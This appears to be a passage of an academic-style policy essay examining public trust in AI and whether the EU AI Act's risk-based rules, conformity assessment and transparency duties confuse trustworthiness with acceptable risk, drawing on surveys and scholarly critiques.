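Individual notices and explanations may matter less to trust than the belief that somebody competent is in charge. The largest survey on the subject, the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, partly supports this. Researchers from the university and the consulting firm KPMG questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, and 43 per cent thought existing regulation was adequate, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*.

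*Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) reports the Melbourne researchers' statistical model of the factors linked to trust in AI. Confidence in how companies and governments develop and regulate AI had the strongest link, with a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and 0.11 for knowledge and training.

This is the best evidence for the European strategy, but it comes from surveying people at a single point in time. People may think well of AI's developers and regulators because they already like AI. Confidence in the companies that develop AI is also so similar to trust in AI that a strong link between the two is not surprising.

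Denmark and Romania show that good rules and confidence in rules are different things. The EU's AI Act covers both countries, yet Romanians rated the safeguards around AI at 4.2 on a seven-point scale and Danes rated them at 3.7. Romanians also trusted AI slightly more, at 4.1 against 3.8, although far fewer Romanians than Danes trust their own parliament. The Romanian sample had more university graduates, which may have affected the comparison. Most of the Act's duties had not started when the survey took place, so people were not judging how the law works in practice.

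### Wide use beside wide distrust

The White Paper treated lack of trust as a main obstacle to the use of AI. Since then, use has spread quickly even though trust has hardly changed.

A survey published by Rutgers University found that 72 per cent of American adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in November 2024, while overall confidence in AI stayed at 46 per cent. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 American adults in March, found that 51 per cent had used AI to research a topic, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. Only 21 per cent thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, a figure that had barely changed.

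AP-NORC (2026) found that adults had somewhat more confidence in AI-generated information than in 2024, but 49 per cent still had little or no confidence that it was reliable. Daily use of chatbots had risen from 6 to 11 per cent.

Similarly, Danes and Romanians trust AI about equally, but in 2025, 48.4 per cent of Danes had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 17.8 per cent of Romanians. Lucau and colleagues think digital skills and opportunities to use AI at work or in education explain the difference better than trust does, but they warn that a comparison of two countries cannot prove this. In the Melbourne survey, which asked about all kinds of AI, Romanians even reported slightly more use than Danes, but its online samples in countries like Romania over-represent young, urban and educated people.

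The surveys are strong evidence that AI can spread without trust. People use a tool they doubt because it saves time or because they have to. In the Rutgers survey, 31 per cent of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. Trust may still have some influence, since more people might use AI if they trusted it, and national averages cannot show whether the people who trust it most also use it most.

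People who doubt AI are not always careful with it, either. The Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 1,501 American adults polled in May 2026 had, in the past week, acted on an AI answer without checking it. Under Ferrario's definition, they trusted the AI on that occasion, whatever they might say about their trust in AI.

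Trust seems to matter more for decisions about people than for answers to their questions. Fewer than one in ten respondents in the Rutgers survey would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. For each decision in the survey, 45 to 54 per cent did not want AI involved at all. The last step of the argument has a different problem here, because the people who would have to trust the system do not choose it. An employer can buy a hiring program that every applicant distrusts, and applicants still have to use it if they want the job. A benefits claimant likewise cannot take her claim to a competing office.

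### Transparency that people are owed anyway

The evidence counts against the promise that transparency will lead people to trust and use AI. It weakens the case for a duty of transparency much less, because UNESCO's main reasons for that duty, such as protecting people's ability to challenge decisions, do not depend on how people feel about AI. A rejected job applicant who learns that a program ranked her near the bottom may well trust the employer less, but she can now ask for an explanation and look for a mistake.

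Laux and colleagues make a similar distinction. They take the fact that openness sometimes lowers trust as evidence that people's attitudes are hard to engineer, but not as a reason to think that requiring transparency is a mistake. The loss of trust may even be appropriate, for example when readers trusted an article only because they wrongly thought a journalist had written it and a truthful notice corrects them.

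The public also wants the information. About three-quarters of respondents in the Rutgers survey said employers, companies and schools should disclose when AI evaluates people or makes decisions about them, and fewer than 6 per cent disagreed. In the experiment by Prajod and colleagues, around two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed notices, even though these were the notices that lowered trust.

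Disclosure can lower readers' trust without helping them tell true content from false. Prajod and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a human or an AI had written them. In another study, naming the sources behind an article reduced the loss of trust, probably because it gave readers something better than the label to judge the article by.

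A publisher could also avoid the loss by using the shortest notice the law allows and linking to the details. This could be a sensible design, since most participants who preferred a one-line notice wanted the details available on demand. But it would be a bad sign if the publisher chose it because fewer readers would click the link.

If openness about using AI reduces trust, companies have a reason to avoid it. Suppose a newspaper would lose 100 subscribers by disclosing that it uses AI, and 250 if it kept quiet and somebody exposed it later. (Schilke and Reimann found that exposure does more damage than disclosure.) Keeping quiet would then lose fewer subscribers on average as long as the risk of exposure was below 40 per cent. The OECD hoped that firms would compete to be trustworthy, but in this case the firm that hides its use of AI best loses the fewest subscribers. A legal duty to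 disclose, enforced with inspections and fines, can change that calculation even if it does nothing for the newspaper's reputation.

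## The criticism that risk-based rules confuse trustworthiness with acceptable risk

The AI Act is meant to promote "trustworthy" AI, but it does not define the word. Most of its duties for high-risk systems are about risk, which providers must reduce until someone judges the remaining risk acceptable. Laux and colleagues argue that the EU has equated trustworthiness with acceptable risk, although a system can have one without the other.

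### How the Act sorts uses by risk

The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. The definition does not include who would suffer the harm or who would profit from the system.

The Commission's 2021 proposal distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risk, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service. The tiers of the final Act are roughly these:

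- Prohibited practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment.
- High-risk systems, in listed uses such as hiring, education, benefits and policing, or in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.
- Systems with transparency duties only, such as most chatbots.
- Everything else, such as spam filters, with hardly any duties.

General-purpose models have their own rules, which depend on what the models can do.

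A system's risk tier depends mainly on its use and hardly at all on its quality, so an excellent hiring program and a terrible one are both high-risk.

For products, a lot depends on whether the AI is a "safety component". Under the amended definition that Osborne Clarke prints, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider determines the purpose, and the preamble to the European Union's 2026 amendment excludes functions that serve only convenience or better performance. For example, a system that stops lift doors from closing on passengers is a safety component, but one that predicts where people will be waiting for the lift usually is not, unless its failure could hurt someone.

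A system's tier can also depend on a judgement about its safeguards. Under the new prohibitions, a provider may not sell an image generator that foreseeably produces realistic nude pictures of real people without their consent, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the European Union, these must match the state of the art and prevent such pictures or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. An illegal generator could therefore become legal after an update to its safeguards.

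### What Article 9 lets a provider accept

The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the official text on risk management as of July 2026. A provider whose hiring program misjudges people with career gaps would have to take several steps.

The provider has to identify the risk and estimate how serious it is, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone below a certain score. It then has to reduce the risk through design as far as technically feasible, perhaps by retraining the program without employment dates. If some risk remains, the provider adds controls where appropriate, such as a prompt to look again at applicants with gaps, and gives the employer the necessary information. It tests the program against measures and thresholds it set in advance.

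Article 9 requires that the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, be "judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who judges this or by what standard. In practice, the judgment falls first to the provider, which has to run the whole process.

Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply for jobs, and 1,000 of them have a career gap:

| | Wrongly rejected by recruiters alone | Wrongly rejected with the program |
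|---|---|---|
| 1,000 applicants with a gap | 50 | 60 |
| 9,000 applicants without a gap | 450 | 140 |
| Total | 500 | 200 |

The program has cut wrong rejections by 60 per cent, so the provider may well consider the remaining risk acceptable. A woman who left work for three years to look after her mother may disagree, because more people like her are now wrongly rejected than before. Discrimination law limits what the provider can accept, for example if most people with career gaps are women. Within those limits, someone has to decide whether 310 fewer wrong rejections in one group justify 10 more in another.

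Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If 40 employers in a city buy the same program, all of them may turn down an applicant it misjudges. The provider could argue that these repeated rejections result from its market share and are outside Article 9, although they may be the most serious harm the program causes the applicant.

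### Who checks the provider's judgement

Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 9. Under the 2024 wording of Article 43, as printed in the online edition Springlex, providers in all the listed areas except biometrics carry out this assessment themselves. Providers of biometric systems may do the same if they have fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent testing organisation approved by a national authority.

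AI in regulated products generally goes through the existing checks for those products, which often involve an outside body. So an outsider may examine the AI that controls a lift door, while only the seller assesses a hiring or benefits program before sale.

The provider then adds the CE marking to indicate that the system conforms. On a hiring program, the mark usually means that the seller believes the program complies with the law. This provides some assurance, because authorities can demand the documents and impose fines, but much less than most people would expect from a certificate.

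### The argument against the Act

Laux and colleagues' case can be set out in five steps:

1. The Act treats a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable.
2. Whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgement.
3. The Act leaves this judgement largely to providers and technical experts.
4. Trustworthiness has to be established again and again, so nobody can fix it before a system goes on sale.
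5. Systems that pass may therefore not deserve trust, and people may distrust systems that do deserve it.

They wrote about the 2021 proposal, which lawmakers changed considerably before adopting it, so each step needs checking against the current Act.

### Whether the Act equates the two

The proposal's text supported the criticism fairly directly. Its preamble called for a conformity assessment before sale to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness", and described the requirements as a way to keep out systems with "unacceptable risks". Laux and colleagues note that the Commission's 2020 White Paper had not used the idea of acceptable risk. The idea came from the European expert group's guidelines, whose questions for developers include whether a system makes "an unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions". Both preamble passages remain in the final Act.

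However, acceptable risk is only one of the Act's requirements. A hiring program with very low risks would still fail if it kept no logs or nobody could oversee it. The expert group's principles in the Act's preamble also include fairness and accountability. Under Article 82, an authority can order changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. This power, already in the 2021 proposal, would make little sense if lawmakers thought every compliant system deserved trust.

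The claim is therefore too strong as a reading of the whole Act. It is more accurate about what the Act communicates to the public, because the CE marking indicates only conformity, and the preamble connects conformity with trustworthiness.

*Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026), which warns of "displaced trust", identifies a related gap. The Act promotes trustworthy AI but sets no explicit policy goal for trust between people or in institutions. For example, a hospital could buy only compliant systems and still lose its patients' confidence because its doctors stopped talking to them, and the Act would not treat that loss as a failure.

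### Who decides what is acceptable

Acceptability seems clearly to be a value judgement, as the example of the career gaps shows, but the judgement need not be arbitrary. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links residual risk to the legal principle of proportionality and to official technical standards. A provider could not then reject a cheap safeguard against a serious harm just to save money. But proportionality still requires someone to weigh the provider's costs against harm to other people.

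People who study risk regulation have long disagreed about whether experts should do this weighing. Some argue that the public and politicians regularly misjudge the drawbacks and benefits of new technologies. Others reply that knowing more about a risk does not entitle anyone to impose it on others. The reply is strong here, because an engineer knows better than an applicant how often the program makes mistakes but has no special insight into which mistakes are fair.

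Two studies that Laux and colleagues discuss show what could change if the public had more influence. When the British government asked people about its use of data science, they considered whether the policy was worthwhile and whether data science was better than older methods before they weighed the risks. Article 9 starts later, after the provider has chosen a purpose.

In the other study, respondents were more worried about a program that failed to predict a crime than about one that wrongly predicted one. Many criminal justice systems have the opposite priority. If these respondents set the thresholds for a program like COMPAS, more people who would never have reoffended might stay in prison. Public participation therefore needs limits that protect individuals.

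The final Act gives more people a role than the proposal did. It added Article 27, which requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee the system and how those affected can complain. They must also notify the authority of the result. These duties apply to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance.

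The benefits office would therefore have to make its own assessment, but an ordinary private employer with a hiring program would not. Even the benefits office would not have to ask claimants what they think. Article 27 also sets no threshold above which the deployer must give up its plan.

Laux and colleagues also criticised the proposal for giving no defined role to the people AI makes decisions about. The final Act lets them complain to an authority and, under Article 86, demand an explanation of certain decisions. These rights are an improvement, but they apply after the decision. A claimant can challenge how the office treated her without having had any say in how many mistakes were acceptable.

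Using notified bodies more often would not necessarily solve the problem, because the provider pays the notified body and can usually choose which one to use. Laux and colleagues fear that a body that wants repeat business will be lenient, especially if a few large AI companies become its main customers. Providers have no such choice for systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, where a public authority acts as the notified body if the procedure requires one. Extending that rule, or letting an authority assign the notified body, would remove part of the incentive to be lenient.

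The 2026 amendment moves some of the judgement to the Commission. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where requirements for AI in products, including those in Article 9, can be limited because other EU law protects people at least as well. The overall level of protection may not fall. Deciding whether two laws protect people equally is again partly a value judgement, but a public institution now makes it.

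Raposo (2026) makes the opposite criticism in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. He thinks the Act overregulates and requires too much of high-risk systems, and calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real". The two criticisms are compatible, because a provider could spend a lot of money on documents without giving applicants any better reason to trust its program.

### Whether trustworthiness can be settled before sale

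Laux and colleagues think it is futile to label a complex system trustworthy before it is on the market. In their view, trustworthiness requires repeated checks, communication and accountability for both the technology and the institutions that use it.

This is true of trustworthiness but somewhat unfair to the Act. Article 9 describes risk management as a continuous process throughout the system's life, and the proposal contained much the same idea. Under Article 72, the provider must keep collecting and analysing data about how the system performs in use. The provider must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The 2026 amendment also allows deployers, exceptionally and under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias. Previously, the Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk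 systems.

According to Ferrario (2026) in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, the conformity assessment establishes what the system is for and what counts as proper functioning, and monitoring tracks whether it still functions properly. If the provider or someone else makes a "substantial modification", the system counts as new and needs another assessment.

The weak point is deciding when that has happened. Ferrario describes a hospital that uses AI to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system every night for about a month, adds rules to treat older patients more fairly, and adds a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers make further changes. Accuracy remains stable, so the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians think it needs a new assessment and some no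 longer trust it.

According to Ferrario, a system stays the same only if it keeps the same function, the same commitments about how it should work, and the same level of success in meeting them. The hospital's system would fail this test unless the provider had planned for the changes from the start. The Act's test is similar but easier to pass. A change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the initial assessment and affects compliance, or if it alters the intended purpose. A provider that describes its future updates broadly enough may avoid a second assessment.

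Much of this process is also unfinished. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, which will include a template, is due on 2 September 2027, according to *Article 72*, an online commentary on the amended Act. The duties for listed uses begin three months later.

The Act does require continued checks, but these mostly involve the provider, the deployer and the authority. Applicants and patients do not receive the monitoring data. If a program gets worse in its third year, the provider may know and the authority may find out, but the people it assesses have no more information than they had on the first day. The objection that trustworthiness also requires communication is therefore stronger than the objection that the Act treats trustworthiness as permanently settled.

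### What the review adds

One reason to conclude that trust and trustworthiness can diverge is that a system that passes may not deserve trust if the provider's judgement was poor or self-serving, or if the system has since changed. This follows from the argument about who decides. The final Act has reduced the danger but not removed it.

Whether people distrust a system that deserves trust is a question of evidence. Laux and colleagues searched two research databases in April 2022 and found 541 different papers on AI, trust and the public sector. After screening, they kept 71, of which 38 mainly discussed how things should be and 33 mainly how things are. Only 13 of the first group and nine of the second covered all three topics they were looking for: citizens as the people who trust, institutions as part of what they trust, and trust as the outcome to be explained.

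The 13 papers mostly favour public accountability and wider participation, which fits badly with a law that relies on experts. But they acknowledge that most citizens lack the technical knowledge to take part on equal terms.

Studies of whether people trust algorithms have had mixed results. In one experiment, people in the United States trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones, even though they accepted that an algorithm might be quicker and cheaper. In another experiment, on forecasting world events and repeat offending, people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from human experts. A Japanese study found that people trusted a government chatbot less on parental support than on sorting waste. Chinese citizens who had just used a tax robot called "Tax Baby" showed no significant change in their trust in government.

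More people in Japan trusted an AI-assisted plan for nursing care when they learned that a human was still involved in the decision. Laux and colleagues warn that such assurances may raise trust even if the human has almost no effect.

The review shows that one law for all kinds of AI can hardly produce the right amount of trust in each. It provides little evidence on whether the Act's definition of trustworthiness is correct, which is a question about concepts and law. None of the nine empirical studies had participants from the EU, and the search took place before most people had used a chatbot. The review's restriction to the public sector also matters, because a public body needs to justify its power in a way that a music service does not. Outside that sector, the findings apply best to employers, banks and other organisations that also leave people little choice.

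### Trust as a relationship

Some critics would object to the Act even if independent experts made every judgement about risk, because they think it confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk.

Solaiman (2025), in *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust*, argues that risk-based rules confuse trustworthiness with acceptable risk in healthcare, where trust depends on relationships between patients, clinicians and regulators, and on what people think a system's makers intend. A patient may accept an accurate program because her doctor has explained why he uses it, but reject the same program if she suspects that the hospital wants to save money on doctors, even though the risk is the same. Solaiman proposes a Bill of Rights for AI in healthcare that would include measures to build trust and clarify what people can expect.

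Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, go further and deny that trustworthiness is a property a system gains by meeting standards. They describe trust as a moral relationship that people experience over time, drawing on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. On this view, a company that wants to introduce a diagnostic program should work with local communities from the beginning, and record whom it consulted and how their values shaped the program. They also see distrust among people who have suffered discrimination as legitimate rather than as a mistake for a regulator to correct.

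Both criticisms identify something that a risk assessment misses, but they are less convincing as arguments against having one. Developers can have a good relationship with a community and still not know that their program overlooks skin cancer on dark skin, and people who like the developers may even check the program less carefully. Long-term collaboration would also be hard to require of a company that sells the same program in 27 countries, though it is more realistic for a hospital or a benefits office, which deals with the same people for years.

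Amugongo and colleagues also raise the charge of "ethics washing", meaning that organisations use ethical principles to look legitimate without changing what they do or who has power. This charge is strongest against texts that nobody enforces, since a company can publish the European expert group's seven requirements and follow none of them. Laux and colleagues describe a similar problem, "framework shopping", in which a developer picks whichever voluntary definition of trustworthy AI suits its business. They regard this as a reason to have a law. A provider can still exploit the Act by advertising its own conformity assessment as proof that people should trust it, but it risks a fine if the assessment is false.

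### What defenders of risk-based rules can reply

Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, defend the Act's approach by looking at the whole system of rules instead of the single product. Nobody can investigate everything they depend on. A hospital patient does not need to examine the pharmacist's training or the dosage software, because other people are responsible for checking them. Ho and Caals think the Act divides this work among providers, deployers, authorities and EU bodies. Its requirements serve as "proxies of trustworthiness", signs for people who cannot inspect the system itself.

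This answers the complaint that the Act relies on experts, since every modern society must rely on them, but it does not show that these particular proxies are good. A proxy is useful only if systems that have it deserve trust more often than systems that lack it, and a seller's assessment of its own product is a weak sign by that measure. Ho and Caals do not expect the usual proxies to be adequate when companies test new systems under supervision or in real-world conditions. They think trust has to be participatory in those settings.

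Johann Laux offers another answer in a separate article on human oversight. Democracies limit officials' terms, divide power and let courts review decisions, and people can trust these institutions partly because they are built on distrust. Laux wants to apply this to the people who oversee AI, for example through limited mandates, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. The same idea would work for conformity assessment. If providers knew that an authority would re-examine one in twenty self-assessments, chosen at random, the rest would also be more believable.

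A simpler defence is that a product-safety law need only make products safe. Nobody faults toaster safety rules, for example, for failing to create a relationship of trust. Deleting "trustworthy" from the AI Act would leave every provider's duties unchanged, so the criticism may be only about a word.

This is partly true, and the EU could have avoided much of the dispute by promising safe and lawful AI. But the comparison with a toaster works poorly for many high-risk uses. A toaster's owner chose it, benefits from it and notices when it fails, whereas a job applicant did not choose the hiring program, the employer gets most of the benefit, and she may never learn that it misjudged her. "Safe" is also easier to define for a toaster, because hardly anyone disagrees that an electric shock is bad. Dropping the word "trustworthy" would not settle who may decide which risks the applicant has to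 accept.

Independent certification is one proposal for improving the signs people rely on. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes responsible AI, which is about a company's internal processes, from trustworthy AI, which is about verified real-world results. Independent certifiers would check those results, including whether a system does any good. A hiring program that harmed nobody but chose candidates no better than a lottery would fail this check, even though it would pass most risk assessments.

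They explain the need for this with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". If buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, they will not pay more for good ones, and careful sellers cannot recover their costs. Voluntary disclosure does not solve this problem, because a firm that documents its system's weaknesses helps its competitors and anyone who wants to sue it, while a firm that discloses nothing avoids this risk. In a survey they cite, 73 per cent of 56 venture-capital practitioners thought that companies with stronger responsible practices would probably do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

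Certification would fit the continuing process that Laux and colleagues call for, as long as certificates expired and certifiers looked at systems in use. But if AI companies pay the certifiers, the certifiers have the same reason to be lenient as notified bodies do. Results are also harder to measure than procedures. To find out whether a hiring program rejected the right people, a certifier would need to know how those people would have done in the job.

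### Whether the criticism applies to the other texts

The other instruments also deal with risk, but in different ways.

| Text | Approach to risk | Who judges what is acceptable | Does the criticism apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Tiers, with a duty to make remaining risk acceptable | Mainly the provider, subject to authorities | Partly |
| OECD Recommendation | Continuing risk management, without tiers or a threshold | Companies and other AI actors | Hardly to the definition, fully to who judges |
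| UNESCO Recommendation | Justify the use of AI first, then prevent harm | States and AI actors, with public participation | Mostly not |
| Council of Europe treaty | Graduated measures according to severity and probability | Each party | Partly |

Under OECD principle 1.5(c), AI actors should continuously manage risks in every phase of a system's life. The OECD does not equate trustworthiness with acceptable risk, because it ties trustworthy AI to all its principles and sets no level of acceptable risk. But it leaves judging risk to companies even more than the AI Act does, because no authority can overrule them.

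Paragraph 26 of UNESCO's text requires that the choice to use AI at all be justified. The method must be proportionate to a legitimate aim, and AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. The British participants thought about data science in a similar order. UNESCO also calls for different groups to take part in governing AI. Amugongo and colleagues nevertheless count both the OECD and UNESCO texts among the approaches that treat trust as a matter of compliance. This description is fair to the many checklists based on these texts, but less fair to UNESCO's own text, which leaves societies free to reject a technology that meets every standard.

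Article 16 of the treaty requires each party to have measures for identifying, preventing and reducing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must repeat these measures throughout a system's life and, where appropriate, take account of the views of people whose rights are at stake. They must also consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. Article 9 of the AI Act has no provision for considering affected people's views, so the treaty comes closer to the participation Laux and colleagues want, although "where appropriate" lets each government decide when to consider them.

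But Article 12 of the treaty has its own problem, because it calls on parties to promote the reliability of AI systems "and trust in their outputs". The quoted phrase is about people's attitude, whereas the AI Act at least aims for systems that deserve trust. A government could follow Article 12 by persuading officials to question a benefits program less. If the program then wrongly stopped a payment, the claimant would have a harder time finding someone willing to doubt the program.
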